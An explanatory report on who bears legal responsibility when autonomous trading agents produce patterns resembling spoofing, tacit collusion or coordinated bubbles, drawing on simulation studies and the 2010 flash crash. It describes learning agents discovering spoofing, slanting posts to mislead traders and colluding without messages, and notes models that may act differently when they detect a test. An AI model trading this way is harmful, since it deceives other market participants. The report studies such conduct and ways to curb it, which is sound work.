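# Who is responsible when autonomous agents together produce what looks like deliberate manipulation

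## Order books, trading agents and the states of mind the law distinguishes

Market manipulation is conduct that gives other traders a false picture of supply, demand or price, though the exact definition varies between statutes. Many of the prohibitions depend on what a person intended. But software now places many of the orders on financial exchanges, and some of that software consists of agents, which are programs that choose and carry out actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. Agents can produce a pattern that looks like deliberate manipulation even though nobody designed them to. A regulator, a court or a firm's compliance office then has to decide who is responsible.

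The Wharton economist Goldstein, in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, describes a case of this kind in a simulated market. Several learning programs traded for profit, with some information about an asset's true value. They traded alongside price followers, who buy because a price has been rising and sell because it has been falling. When the asset's true value rose, the programs bought together and drove the price above it. Then they sold down their holdings and the price fell back, a reversal that Goldstein (2026) likens to a crash. The programs profited at the expense of the price followers. Nobody had told them to do any of this, and they exchanged no messages. Behaviour that arises from learning or from interaction between agents, without anyone programming it, is usually called emergent behaviour.

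In *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, Goldstein's co-author Dou (2026) writes that the result appears when feedback trading is strong, meaning that enough money is traded in the direction of recent price moves. It does not require a group of agents, since *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets* (2026) describes a single self-interested agent that profits, cycle after cycle, from the herding of small investors.

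It is uncertain how far this applies to a real exchange. Goldstein argues that such experiments are more credible than laboratory experiments on people, because a program does not behave differently in a laboratory. That is reasonable for the simple learning programs in these experiments, but it is much weaker support for the realism of the market around them, since the researchers also wrote the price followers. Researchers also have no data on which real traders use which algorithms, so they cannot check directly.

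### How an order book works

An order book is the public list of unfilled orders to buy and sell on an exchange. An order to buy is a bid, and an order to sell is usually called an offer. Here is a small invented book for corn futures, which are contracts to buy or sell corn at an agreed price on a later date.

| Side | Price per bushel | Contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Offer | $3.08 | 30 |
| Offer | $3.07 | 20 |
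| Bid | $3.03 | 20 |
| Bid | $3.02 | 30 |
| Bid | $3.00 | 5 |

The highest bid is $3.03 and the lowest offer is $3.07. The gap between them is the spread, and the midpoint, $3.05, serves as the market price. Nothing trades yet, because no buyer will pay what any seller wants. Now someone places an order to buy 25 contracts at up to $3.08. The exchange matches it with the lowest offers first, 20 contracts at $3.07 and five at $3.08. The lowest remaining offer is now $3.08, so the midpoint rises to $3.055. An unmatched order stays in the book until someone trades against it or its owner cancels it.

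A large order can also move the price even if nobody trades against it, because everybody can see it. If someone adds an offer to sell 200 contracts at $3.04 to the original book, the midpoint drops at once to $3.035. More importantly, the book now shows 250 contracts for sale against bids for 55. A trader bidding $3.03 has reason to think that a big seller is in a hurry and that corn will soon be cheaper, so she cancels and bids lower. Another trader who was about to sell cuts his asking price to sell first.

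Traders who react like this are not being foolish. Gould and Bonart (2015), in *Queue Imbalance as a One-Tick-Ahead Price Predictor in a Limit Order Book*, tested a simple measure of lopsidedness at the front of the book:

I = (bids − offers) / (bids + offers)

It counts only the quantities at the highest bid and the lowest offer. It runs from −1, which suggests very strong selling pressure, to 1, which suggests very strong buying pressure. In the corn book it starts at zero (20 against 20), and the new offer lowers it to (20 − 200) / 220, or about −0.82. For each of ten heavily traded Nasdaq stocks in 2014, the measure helped predict the direction of the next price move. Compared with a guess that ignored the book, it improved predictions by about 50 to 60% for low-priced stocks, where the minimum price step of one cent is large relative to the price, and by about 10 to 30% for high-priced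 ones. Presumably the signal works because most large orders are sincere, which is also why an insincere one can mislead traders who rely on it.

Fabre and Challet (2025) estimate the effect of a single insincere order in *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*. They trained a neural network on bitcoin and ether orders from the exchange Coinbase to predict the price move over the next second, then fed it hypothetical orders. Large bids near the best price raised the predicted price, and large offers lowered it. The effect was greatest for orders of $50,000 or more within a few hundredths of a percent of the best price. The order did not have to be at the very front of the book, where a manipulator would run the greatest risk of having it filled. These are a model's predictions, averaged over only ten sampled moments for each order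 size and distance from the best price, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its exact magnitude.

The same paper estimates that 31% of large orders "could spoof the market". That figure covers orders capable of shifting the price to someone's advantage, whatever the people behind them intended, so it is not a crime rate.

### Spoofing

Spoofing is placing an order with the intent to cancel it before anyone trades against it, usually to mislead others about supply or demand. Judge Ripple (2017) explains the scheme with corn in *USA v. Michael Coscia*, the ruling that upheld a futures trader's conviction for spoofing. A trader wants to buy at $3.00 while the market stands at $3.05. Nobody has any reason to accept that bid, which is the five-contract bid on the bottom line of the book above. So the trader places large sell orders at $3.04, then $3.03, and on down, until the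 market seems full of sellers and the price reaches $3.00. Someone then sells to the small bid, and within milliseconds the trader cancels the large orders.

Then the trader runs the scheme in reverse, placing a small offer at $3.10 and then large bids at $3.01, $3.02, $3.03 and upwards, until the market seems full of buyers and somebody pays $3.10. The trader has made ten cents a bushel, although nothing about corn has changed. The large orders stand for only fractions of a second, because anyone who traded against them would leave the spoofer with a huge position at a bad price.

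Honest traders cancel orders too. Someone who offers 200 contracts, sees a weather report and withdraws the offer may leave much the same entries in the exchange's records as a spoofer does. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator, took the position in *Antidisruptive Practices Authority* (2013) that a cancellation is not spoofing if the order was part of a good-faith attempt to trade. The difference lies in what someone intended when the order was placed. When a program places the order, it is not obvious whose intent matters, and the answer depends a good deal on how the program came to do what it does.

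### What a person decides in each kind of program

The oldest kind of trading program follows fixed rules that a person wrote. Michael Coscia, the defendant in the corn ruling, used two of these. Their programmer, Jeremiah Park, testified that they cancelled the large orders when a set time had passed (usually milliseconds), when part of a large order had been filled, or when the small orders had been completely filled. Such a program can still surprise its owner when its orders interact with those of other programs, but anyone who reads its rules can see why it cancelled an order.

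In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a program tries actions and keeps those that bring more reward. Goldstein's programs use a version called Q-learning. Each one keeps a table of the estimated profit from each action in each market situation. Suppose the estimate for buying in a rising market is 10, and the latest attempt suggests 20. If the program gives new experience a weight of 0.1, the estimate becomes 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 20 = 11. The program experiments a lot early on, and later it mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. After enough rounds, the table amounts to a trading strategy, though no person wrote any of its entries.

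People still make many of the decisions that shape what a trading agent does. In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, Byrd (2025) built a learning stock trader for a simulated market. Byrd let the agent observe its holdings, its open orders and snapshots of the order book at five-second intervals. It could buy or sell, holding at most 1,000 shares in either direction, and pick a sentiment between −1 and 1. A language model turned that sentiment into a social media post, using a prompt that Byrd wrote, and another simulated trader read the posts and traded on them. The agent's reward was the percentage change in the value of its portfolio. It learned to slant the posts for profit without being told to mislead anyone, but Byrd's design had given it both the means to post and a trader that acted on the posts.

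The actions an agent is permitted to take can matter as much as its reward. *Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2023) reports an earlier experiment in which an agent with no aim except profit discovered spoofing as its best strategy. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025), which surveys this research, adds that the agent had to be able to place and cancel orders that wait in the book. A person grants that permission, but granting it is ordinary, so it would be harsh to infer much guilt from it.

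A language-model agent gets its goal in words. A customer might ask it to grow an account by 10% without taking big risks, and a general-purpose model, which some company had already trained on other material, turns the request into orders. People chose the model, the wording, the tools and the amount of money, but quite possibly nobody chose a trading strategy. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) put fourteen such models into a simulated auction, where price bubbles formed. During the bubbles, the models' written reasoning focused on chasing the rise, while at other times it focused on what the asset was worth. Changing the prompt changed how the models traded, so whoever writes the prompt is making a trading decision, perhaps without realizing it. Investigators will be tempted to rely on the written reasoning, since a table of numbers comes with no explanation, but the reasoning may not describe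 what actually produced the trade.

### From accident to intent

Scienter is the legal term for the state of mind that a prohibition requires. The Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal statutes, defines four such states, and Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* ranks them from most to least culpable: purposely, knowingly, recklessly, negligently. An accident ranks below all four. The differences are easiest to see when the trading pattern stays the same and only what the people knew changes. Suppose a firm's program posts offers to sell 200 corn contracts and withdraws them milliseconds later. The price dips, and other traders sell too cheaply.

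The withdrawn orders could be an accident. In this scenario, the firm really wanted to sell, but a fault at the exchange cut its connection and a safety feature withdrew its open orders, as it should. The firm had tested the system and was monitoring it.

Negligence means failing to notice a serious risk that a careful person would have noticed. For example, an engineer installs an update without running the usual tests, never considering the danger that a careful engineer would have seen. A mistake in the update then makes the program withdraw every large order as soon as it appears.

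Suppose instead that the firm runs the tests and they show large orders being placed and cancelled while the simulated price falls. The head of trading reads the report and switches the program on anyway, with no limit on cancellations, because a competitor is already making money. This is recklessness, a departure from ordinary care so extreme that the actor must have been aware of the risk.

A month later, the same head of trading has seen the logs every evening. The orders practically always vanish and the price practically always dips. The head of trading does not want this and would be just as happy to earn the money some other way, but leaves the program running while practically certain that it will happen again tomorrow, and so acts with knowledge.

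A trader acts with intent when placing misleading orders is the goal. The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *General requirements of culpability*, an enacted version of the code, describes intent as a person's "conscious object" to engage in the conduct or cause the result. Coscia is a real example, since Park testified that Coscia had asked for programs that would act "like a decoy".

The state of mind a prosecutor must prove depends on the prohibition. The CFTC treated recklessness as enough for disorderly trading around the market's close but not for spoofing. WilmerHale's *CFTC Staff Finalizes Guidance on Anti-Disruptive Trading Practices*, a law firm's summary, confirms that the final guidance still required more than recklessness for spoofing. The head of trading who ignored the test report could therefore break the rule on disorderly trading without breaking the rule on spoofing, even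 with the same program.

A state of mind is also always about something in particular. Pennsylvania's statute requires one separately for each material element of an offence. A firm may intend its program to withdraw orders after half a second and have no idea that the withdrawals mislead anyone, so a question about the firm's intent has to specify whether it concerns the withdrawals or their misleading effect.

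### Designer, deployer and user

So far "the firm" has meant everyone on the human side, but there can be up to three parties. The designer is the person or company that builds or trains the agent or the model behind it. The deployer is the firm that puts the agent into operation and controls its access to the market. The user is the customer who gives the agent a goal and money or authority, but did not build it and does not run its infrastructure.

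One firm can fill all three roles by training its own agent, connecting it to the exchange and trading its own capital, in which case it has no one else to blame. In Coscia's case the roles were partly separate, since Park wrote the programs and Coscia commissioned and ran them. They are fully separate when a laboratory trains a language model, a brokerage connects it to customer accounts and a customer types in a goal. Retail customers are starting to take that last role. Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026) reports that lawmakers were questioning the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US securities regulator, about such trading after the brokerage Robinhood launched AI trading tools.

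An investigator has to assess the states of mind of an agent's designer, deployer and user separately, because each knows different things. The designer has the training records and test results. The deployer has the order logs and can switch the agent off. The user may know only the goal and the account balance. In a single episode, the designer could be negligent, the deployer reckless and the user blameless.

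Goldstein's simulated market would be an even harder case if a different company were behind each program. Each company's log would show an agent that bought a rising asset and later sold it, as many investors do every day. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025) warns that groups of AI systems can produce bad collective outcomes even if each system behaves well. Someone investigating such a market might question every designer, deployer and user and find that none had even been careless.

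## How agents come to manipulate a market without being told to

Q-learning credits an action with its immediate profit and with some of the profit that becomes available afterwards. The example above, in which an estimate rose from 10 to 11, left out this later profit, which is the part of the method that matters most for manipulation. A spoofer's large order earns nothing by itself, and the spoofer intends to cancel it before it trades. A program that considered only the immediate profit from each action would therefore never learn to place such an order, but a Q-learning program can learn to do so because of the profit that becomes available later.

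### Q-learning by hand

The full rule for updating the table is:

Q(s,a) ← (1 − α) Q(s,a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′,a′)]

Here s is the current market situation and a is the action the program takes in it. Q(s,a) is the table's entry for that pair, an estimate of how much profit the action will eventually bring. The reward r is what the action earns right away. The action leads to a new situation, s′, and max Q(s′,a′) is the highest entry among the actions a′ available there. The learning rate α sets the weight of the new experience, and the discount factor γ makes later profit count for a bit less than immediate profit. Both lie between 0 and 1. The arrow means the result on the right replaces the old entry.

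Suppose a program holds some corn contracts and can either sell them at once or post a large bid just below the best price. It has sold at once often enough to put the value of doing so at $10. It has never posted the bid, so that entry is zero. If it posts the bid, other traders see strong demand and the price rises. The program can then sell its contracts at the higher price and cancel the bid, a step it has also never tried. Let α be 0.5 and γ be 0.9.

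While experimenting, the program posts the bid. This earns nothing and leads to a situation where the best entry is still zero, so the entry for posting the bid stays at zero. Then, still experimenting, it sells and cancels, and makes $60. Nothing follows the sale, so the update is:

Q(after the bid, sell and cancel) = 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (60 + 0) = 30

On a later day the program experiments with the bid again. The bid still earns nothing right away, but now it leads to a situation with an entry of 30:

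Q(before the bid, post it) = 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 30) = 13.5

That is more than the $10 from selling at once, so the program will now post the bid whenever it is not experimenting. With repetition, the two entries rise towards 60 and 54.

Nothing in the table represents deception, or even other traders. But all of the 13.5 comes from the sale after the bid, so someone who read the table could see that the bid was useless for buying corn. The habit depends on how other traders react. If they ignored the bid, selling afterwards would fetch the same $10 as before. The entry for posting the bid would then settle at 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the program would go back to selling immediately.

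### One agent that discovers spoofing

*Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015), an early simulation of spoofing, gave its trading program a good deal of help. It models a futures trader's progress as moves on a small grid, where each cell stands for a level of portfolio growth and one cell is the target. Buying or selling one of two contracts moves the trader to a neighbouring cell, at a cost. A blocked cell stands for a contract that nobody will trade at the trader's price. An honest order cannot get past the block, but a manipulative order moves it elsewhere and opens the way to the target. In an illustration using US stock index prices from February to May 1995, manipulation outperformed both honest trading and holding the contracts.

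However, the program had "manipulative buy" and "manipulative sell" on its list of actions from the start, and the researchers had specified what those actions would achieve, so the model cannot show a program discovering spoofing by itself. It can help show when spoofing is profitable for someone who already knows how to do it. Martínez-Miranda and colleagues wanted to know this because a regulator might be able to change those incentives.

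Byrd's program had to build the scheme from ordinary actions. It could buy immediately, post a bid slightly below the market price, refresh that bid, cancel its open orders, sell its holding or do nothing. None of these is improper by itself, and only their order can make them look like spoofing. For example, buying stock, posting three bids, selling the stock and then cancelling the bids fits the pattern of spoofing.

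The simulated market held 1,000 traders who acted on private estimates of the stock's worth, and ten fast traders who predicted short-term price moves from the order book. The fast traders were the potential victims because they relied on the kind of imbalance signal that a large insincere order distorts. Byrd began with a version of the program that could only buy at once, sell or do nothing, and it made an average of $405 a day. Byrd then allowed it to post and cancel bids, let it train for ten simulated market days with profit as its only aim, and measured the next ten. The average rose to about $121,000 a day with bids for 1,500 shares and about $62,000 with bids for 2,500, mostly at the expense of the fast traders. The program occasionally lost a huge amount in a day, and Byrd suspects this happened when somebody traded against the large bids.

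To judge whether this was spoofing, Byrd had trained a neural network to score sequences of twenty consecutive order actions between 0 and 1, using examples from a spoofing program that Byrd wrote by hand. A hand-written honest strategy scored 0.000, a hand-written spoofing strategy scored 0.842, and the learning program averaged 0.755. So "spoofing" in this experiment means trading that resembles a known spoofer's. The score does not measure intent, and Byrd presents the behaviour as inadvertent.

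Byrd then used the recogniser to steer the program away from what it had found. One method changes the reward:

r′ = r × (1 − Θ)

where Θ is the recogniser's score. If the program makes $1,000 by a sequence that scores 0.9, it learns as though it had made $100. The other method leaves the reward alone. It checks each possible next action against the program's recent history and makes the program less likely to choose one that would complete a suspicious sequence.

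| Version of the program | Mean daily profit | Recogniser's score | Mean result for order-book readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unable to post or cancel bids | $405 | 0.000 | −$1,776 |
| Free to do so, no steering | $61,764 | 0.755 | −$756,587 |
| Reward reduced | $19,987 | 0.072 | −$86,130 |
| Suspicious actions made less likely | $21,871 | 0.043 | −$83,964 |

Steering cut the program's profit by about two thirds. Byrd counts the outcome as a success, because the program hardly triggered the recogniser and still earned around $20,000 a day, compared with around $500 for the honest versions. But a profit that large is odd for a supposedly honest program, and the order-book readers still lost nearly fifty times as much as they lost to the version that could not post bids. The program may have found a legitimate use for waiting orders that Byrd's hand-written honest strategy had missed. Or it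 may have found another way to mislead the same traders, one that a recogniser trained on a single style of spoofing does not detect. The averages do not show which of these happened, and Byrd concedes that the method can only inhibit behaviour that the recogniser recognises.

Another reason for caution is that Byrd checked in advance that a spoofing strategy would be profitable with these actions in this market. That was sensible, because the experiment would have been pointless otherwise. But the result shows only that a program with no aim except profit found spoofing, within ten simulated days, when it was available and profitable.

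### Two agents that hold back

The other traders in Byrd's market followed fixed rules. When several programs learn at the same time, each is part of the market that the others are learning about, and new patterns, including collusion, become possible.

Here is an invented example of why traders would want to collude. An asset is worth $12 more than its usual price, and only two traders know it. Each contract either of them buys raises the price by $1, and both pay the final price.

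| First buys | Second buys | Price rises by | First's profit | Second's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | $8 | $16 | $16 |
| 3 | 3 | $6 | $18 | $18 |
| 4 | 3 | $7 | $20 | $15 |

If both buy four, neither can do better by changing only their own order, so this is the competitive outcome. Both make more if they each buy three, but then either trader can raise their own profit to $20 by buying a fourth, which cuts the other's to $15. Human traders usually need some kind of agreement to keep to three.

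Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tested whether Q-learning programs can collude without an agreement. In each period of their simulation, a new, short-lived asset comes to market. Two programs know exactly what it is worth. A "noise trader" buys or sells at random, and a group of investors buys more when the price is low and less when it is high, regardless of news. A market maker (a dealer who takes the other side of everyone's trades) sees only the total of the programs' and the noise trader's orders, and sets a price. The programs cannot see each other's orders or exchange messages. Each learns what order to place based on the current asset's value and the previous asset's value and price.

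The researchers measure collusion by where profits fall between competition and a perfect cartel:

Δ = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit)

A Δ of 0 means full competition and 1 means a perfect cartel. With little random trading, the programs reached about 0.75 and earned about 10% more than they would have under competition. The gain is small despite the high Δ because even a perfect cartel would not earn much more than competing programs. In the example above, a perfect cartel would raise profit by only 12.5%, and a Δ of 0.75 raises it from $16 to $17.50, or about 9%.

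The programs sustained this with what economists call a price-trigger strategy. Both trade cautiously as long as the last price was moderate. If the price moved further than cautious trading would explain, both trade heavily in the next period, which hurts both programs' profits. The expected loss makes taking the extra contract unprofitable.

Dou and colleagues tested this explanation by interfering with the programs after training. They disturbed the price with an unexpected order. The programs did not react when it was 0.25% of a program's typical order, but they responded to orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% with similar bursts of heavy trading, as one would expect if a threshold were involved. The researchers also forced one program to trade more heavily for a single period. It earned more than usual in that period and the other earned less. In the next period, both traded heavily and earned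 less than usual. In the most convincing test, the researchers removed the last price from the programs' tables, so the programs could not detect a deviation, and the extra profit disappeared.

The researchers' explanation is mechanical, and the formula above is enough to follow it. It doesn't require either program to have worked out that the other will retaliate. Early in training, both programs trade more or less at random. Against a random opponent, heavy trading does better on average, so it comes to have the highest value in both tables in every situation. As the programs experiment less, both trade heavily period after period. Prices are extreme and profits are poor, which lowers the table entries for "the last price was extreme".

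The entry for trading heavily after a moderate price also falls. Heavy trading leads to an extreme price, so the term γ max Q(s′,a′) brings one of the already reduced values for extreme prices into the update. The entries for cautious trading hardly change because the programs rarely try it. Eventually the entry for heavy trading after a moderate price falls below the one for cautious trading, and both programs switch. Cautious trading then proves more profitable, which reinforces the switch. But heavy trading still has the highest entry after an extreme price, so the programs respond to one by trading heavily, which acts as the punishment.

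When there is a lot of random trading, the price is a poor guide to what the other program did, so the price-trigger strategy does not form. The programs still earned more than competitive profits, because they learned to avoid bold trades. Suppose that bold trades bring $12 on average and cautious ones $10, that the program's table has both figures right, and that α is 0.1. If a bold trade then loses $40 by chance, its entry becomes 0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × (−40) = 6.8, leaving out the term for future profit. Since that is below 10, the program stops making bold trades and may never correct the entry. If the trade had instead earned $64, the entry would have risen to 17.2, but the program would have kept making bold trades, and ordinary results would have brought the entry back towards 12. Programs tend to abandon bold trades by mistake because the profits on them vary most, which Dou and colleagues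 call over-pruning. When every program does this, they all trade cautiously and earn more than they would in competition.

Dou and colleagues call the two mechanisms "artificial intelligence" and "artificial stupidity". In the noisy market, when they forced one program to trade more heavily for a period, it earned more and the other did not react. Only a mistake in its own table had kept each program from trading more heavily. The researchers still classify this as collusion, because they define collusion by what traders do and earn, and deliberately exclude intent. That definition suits an economist who cares about market quality, since both mechanisms harm the market, but it is less useful to an investigator, because two programs that independently make the same error have not coordinated in any ordinary sense. Whether the law forbids either pattern is a separate question.

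Each program made about 54 per period (in the model's units) in both markets, but the losses were split differently. In the quiet market, almost all of the programs' profit came from the investors who ignore news. In the noisy market, those investors lost about 88 and the noise trader lost about 20. The market maker roughly broke even in both markets.

Over-pruning may not last among real firms. It depends on a learning rate, α, that a person sets, and when Dou and colleagues brought α very close to zero, so that one unlucky trade hardly mattered, most of the extra profit in the noisy market disappeared. A firm whose program learned more accurately than its rival's could also earn more at the rival's expense. The researchers reply that the rival would upgrade too, leaving both worse off. In an extension, they let the programs learn their own α, and the programs settled together on high values,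 which make learning crude. But engineers at a trading firm can choose α themselves. If they compare several learning rates and see that a lower one makes more money, they have little reason to keep the crude version.

The price-trigger version looks more robust on this point, since it persisted when the two programs had quite different learning rates. But it weakened as the number of programs rose beyond three, and a busy exchange has far more than three informed traders.

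### Building up a price and selling together

Holding back, if it is an offence, is a fairly undramatic one. The bubble that learning programs built and then sold off, described at the start of the report, is closer to what most people mean by manipulation and harder for separate traders to produce.

Dou identifies two obstacles. The first is what economists call time inconsistency, in which a plan that suits both programs at the start no longer suits either of them later. Suppose two programs have pushed a price from $100 to $120 and would both do well if they sold gradually. At $120, each would do better still by selling everything before the other starts. The second obstacle is weak punishment. If one program doesn't join in the buying, no large bubble forms, and the other can then do little to punish it.

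The programs got past both obstacles with a more elaborate set of price triggers. They could also push a price below the asset's value and profit from the recovery. Goldstein reports that trading by basic Q-learning did not follow the same path, and calls this version "reactive" because it only adjusts to results it has already had. The programs that built bubbles had an added planning component, which anticipates how an action now will change later situations.

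Planning is a selling point for AI agents of all sorts, and a firm might add it to a trading program simply to split up large orders more cleverly. If the result holds up, the firm could by doing so also make coordinated bubbles possible without intending any manipulation, provided there are enough price followers to exploit.

### Language models as traders

Before its first trade, a language model has already learned from a vast amount of writing about markets, including how bubbles work and how people have manipulated prices, so it does not need millions of trades to come up with a strategy. That writing also covers why manipulation is illegal, so the same training could discourage it.

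The fourteen models that produced price bubbles in the auction described earlier also acted on their stated expectations more consistently than human investors do. People often say that they expect prices to rise and then leave their portfolios alone. If a model nearly always buys when it expects a rise, many copies of it could push a price up quickly without anyone intending it. But the tendency to produce bubbles seems to vary between language models. In other experiments, older models produced fewer bubbles than people do, and some newer reasoning models traded close to what the asset was worth, so a finding about one generation of models may not apply to the next.

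Language models and Q-learning programs can also fail in different ways in the same situation. In an experiment described by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, both kinds of program acted as investors deciding whether to withdraw their money from a mutual fund. Withdrawals can hurt the investors who remain, so each investor has to guess what the others will do. The Q-learning programs generally coordinated well, but they withdrew too much when there was a risk of default, which made the fund more fragile. The language models correctly identified the structure of the problem but formed different beliefs about it, so their group behaviour was harder to predict. Many programs leaving a fund at once could look like a coordinated attack to an outsider, even though nobody in this experiment was trying to manipulate anything.

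The researchers doubt that the two kinds of software would respond alike to swing pricing, a rule under which a fund adjusts its price so that departing investors bear the cost of leaving. If they are right, a regulator would need to know what kind of software was trading in a market to predict how that market would react to a new rule.

Language-model markets are also a poor place to look for spoofing. In the one Lopez (2025) describes, the models are too slow for the simulation to match orders as they arrive, so it executes each round's orders together at the end. A spoofer needs other traders to see an order and react before the spoofer cancels it, and this design prevents that. If no model spoofs in such a market, that isn't evidence that the models are restraining themselves. Lopez also assigned each model a role, such as value investor or contrarian, and the speculator's instructions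 describe someone who "tries to profit from market inefficiencies". When a model with those instructions acts aggressively, it is hard to call the behaviour wholly emergent.

### How far the results carry over to real markets

Goldstein's point that a program behaves the same in a laboratory as in a real market is true of Q-learning. The programs in the collusion experiment based their orders on only two asset values and a price. Given the same three numbers on a real exchange, the same program would place the same order.

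A language model may well recognise the situation described to it. The fourteen models traded in an auction adapted from a design that economists have used with human subjects since 1988 and written about extensively. A model trained on that literature might trade the way the published subjects did, or it might avoid their famous mistake. Developers have also found that some models notice signs of a test and comment on them in their reasoning. Such a model could be more careful in the experiment than it would be with a customer's money, or more reckless if it concludes that the money is not real. Goldstein's point was about reinforcement learning, and it would be a mistake to apply it to language models.

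Training time is a bigger problem for the collusion result. Dou and colleagues ran each simulation until the programs' strategies had not changed for a million periods, which took between about 20 million and 50 billion periods. A period in their model is the entire remaining life of an asset, which they suggest thinking of as an option or future that is about to expire. With one such expiry per trading day, the shortest runs would take almost 80,000 years. They would fit into a single trading day if a period were a millisecond.

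So a firm could not let a program learn this way on a live exchange. It would have to train the program in a simulator, against whatever rivals the firm put there. In the experiment, the two programs learned together, each adjusting to the other over millions of periods, so the result does not show that programs trained separately, by firms that had never been in contact, would hold back when they met. They might if both firms had bought the same software or trained on similar simulators. This objection applies much less to Byrd's result, because ten market days is a realistic amount of training and the program did not need a partner.

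All of these markets are also very simple. The tables in the collusion experiment distinguish only 31 prices, ten asset values and 15 order sizes. That market has no order book, so spoofing is impossible in it. Byrd's market has one, but its fast traders followed the same rule however much they lost. Real fast traders would presumably notice that large bids kept vanishing and give them less weight, or would go out of business. Either would reduce the reward for spoofing.

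More realistic markets may also make it harder for programs to learn the most profitable strategy. *(Deep) Learning to Trade* (Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino, 2025) tested programs that use a neural network instead of the table, in a market calibrated to realistic patterns in returns. The programs' trading followed the same pattern as the theoretical optimum but in some conditions did not go as far. The study did not examine manipulation, but a program that has trouble fully exploiting ordinary patterns would probably also have trouble with a delicate scheme that depends on a rival's cooperation.

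Evidence from real exchanges would be more useful than any of this, but there is very little. Dou and colleagues point out that the Securities and Exchange Commission has approved a Nasdaq order type that uses reinforcement learning, so the technique is in use. They also cite research on German petrol stations as evidence that pricing algorithms can lead to collusion outside the laboratory. But petrol stations can read their rivals' prices off a sign, while traders on an exchange mostly have to infer what their rivals are doing.

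Public market data are anonymous, so, as Byrd notes, nobody can use them to tell whether two orders came from the same trader. Exchanges hold better records, and the Korea Exchange once gave researchers a special data set in which they found widespread spoofing. But even such records show only what each account did, not what any program behind it was trained on or whether a person told it what to do.

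## Reconstructing the event: what flash-crash inquiries could and could not establish

Regulators had unusually good records of the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share prices fell by 5 to 6% in less than five minutes and recovered within about a quarter of an hour. They could identify the account behind every trade in the market where the fall began, but their inquiry found no manipulator. Five years later, US authorities charged a trader with manipulating that market on that day and others, and linked him to the crash. Economists who examined the data disputed the link.

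### The afternoon of 6 May

The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* contains preliminary findings from May 2010, the main findings from September, and an advisory committee's recommendations from February 2011. By May, staff of the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission had found no evidence of a mistyped order, hacking or terrorism, as Compliance Week reported. In September they traced the market's fall to the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index. One contract was worth about $50,000, and all E-mini trading went through a single order book at the Chicago exchange company CME Group.

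| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| About 2:41 | A gradual decline turns into a steep fall |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | Fast traders trade more than 27,000 contracts but buy only about 200 net |
| 2:45:28 | Bids for fewer than 1,050 contracts remain, and the exchange pauses trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price stabilises |
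| 3:08 | The E-mini is back near its earlier level |

The fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, wanted to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. Its program was designed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume "without regard to price or time", according to the staff's description, quoted by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues in *The Flash Crash*. A rule like this is meant to stop a big order from swamping the market, since the program sells less when trading is thin.

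High volume doesn't always mean there are many buyers. If 50,000 contracts changed hands in the last minute, the program sells 4,500. If fast traders then double the volume by passing the same contracts back and forth, the program sells 9,000, although nobody new wants to buy. The fast traders did something like this just before the pause. The 27,000 contracts they traded would have added 2,430 to the program's target for the next minute, more than twice what the remaining bids could absorb.

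Fast traders normally avoid holding large positions for long. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the 16 busiest accounts of this kind never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them, while slower market makers held at most 1,500. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45. Other traders absorbed much of the selling by buying E-minis and simultaneously selling shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Accenture, a consulting company, briefly traded at one cent.

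An investigator has to separate three parts of such an event because each needs different evidence. The trigger starts the price moving, and here it was probably the fund company's order. Amplifiers make the movement bigger, as the 9% rule and the fast traders' reselling seem to have done. Missing buyers would usually have absorbed the selling but had left the market. None of these requires anyone to have acted improperly. CME Group (2010) defended the order as genuine hedging and pointed out that it was only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume. In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded that there was "no one culprit".

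The fast traders who amplified the crash may not have been behaving unusually. Kirilenko and colleagues measured, second by second, how traders' holdings changed as the price changed. For the fast traders, this relationship was the same during the crash as on the previous three days, while for the slower market makers it changed. In an earlier version of the paper, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011) concluded that the fast traders had not triggered the crash but had made it worse. The later version avoids drawing causal conclusions from this comparison, because prices and traders' holdings affect each other. Either way, investigators would probably not find a moment when the fast traders' programs began to misbehave.

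The cause of the recovery is also uncertain. The staff credited the five-second pause in trading, during which traders could still place and withdraw orders. Another paper titled *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) examined the order book to the millisecond and found that prices kept falling for about 15 seconds after trading resumed. They began to rise at about the time a stream of late price reports stopped. For several minutes, reports of some off-exchange trades in a large S&P 500 fund had been arriving up to 90 seconds late without being marked as late. Trading programs might have received conflicting prices and withdrawn until the prices agreed. But the late reports could equally have been a symptom of frantic trading, and Aldrich and colleagues call their observations about them "preliminary and tenuous".

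### The trader whom the first inquiry missed

In April 2015, the CFTC and the US Department of Justice accused Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' home in west London, of spoofing and thereby contributing to the crash. CAIA's *Authorities Offer Revisionism About Flash Crash* (2015), a commentary from an investment association, expressed surprise, since the cause of the crash had seemed settled.

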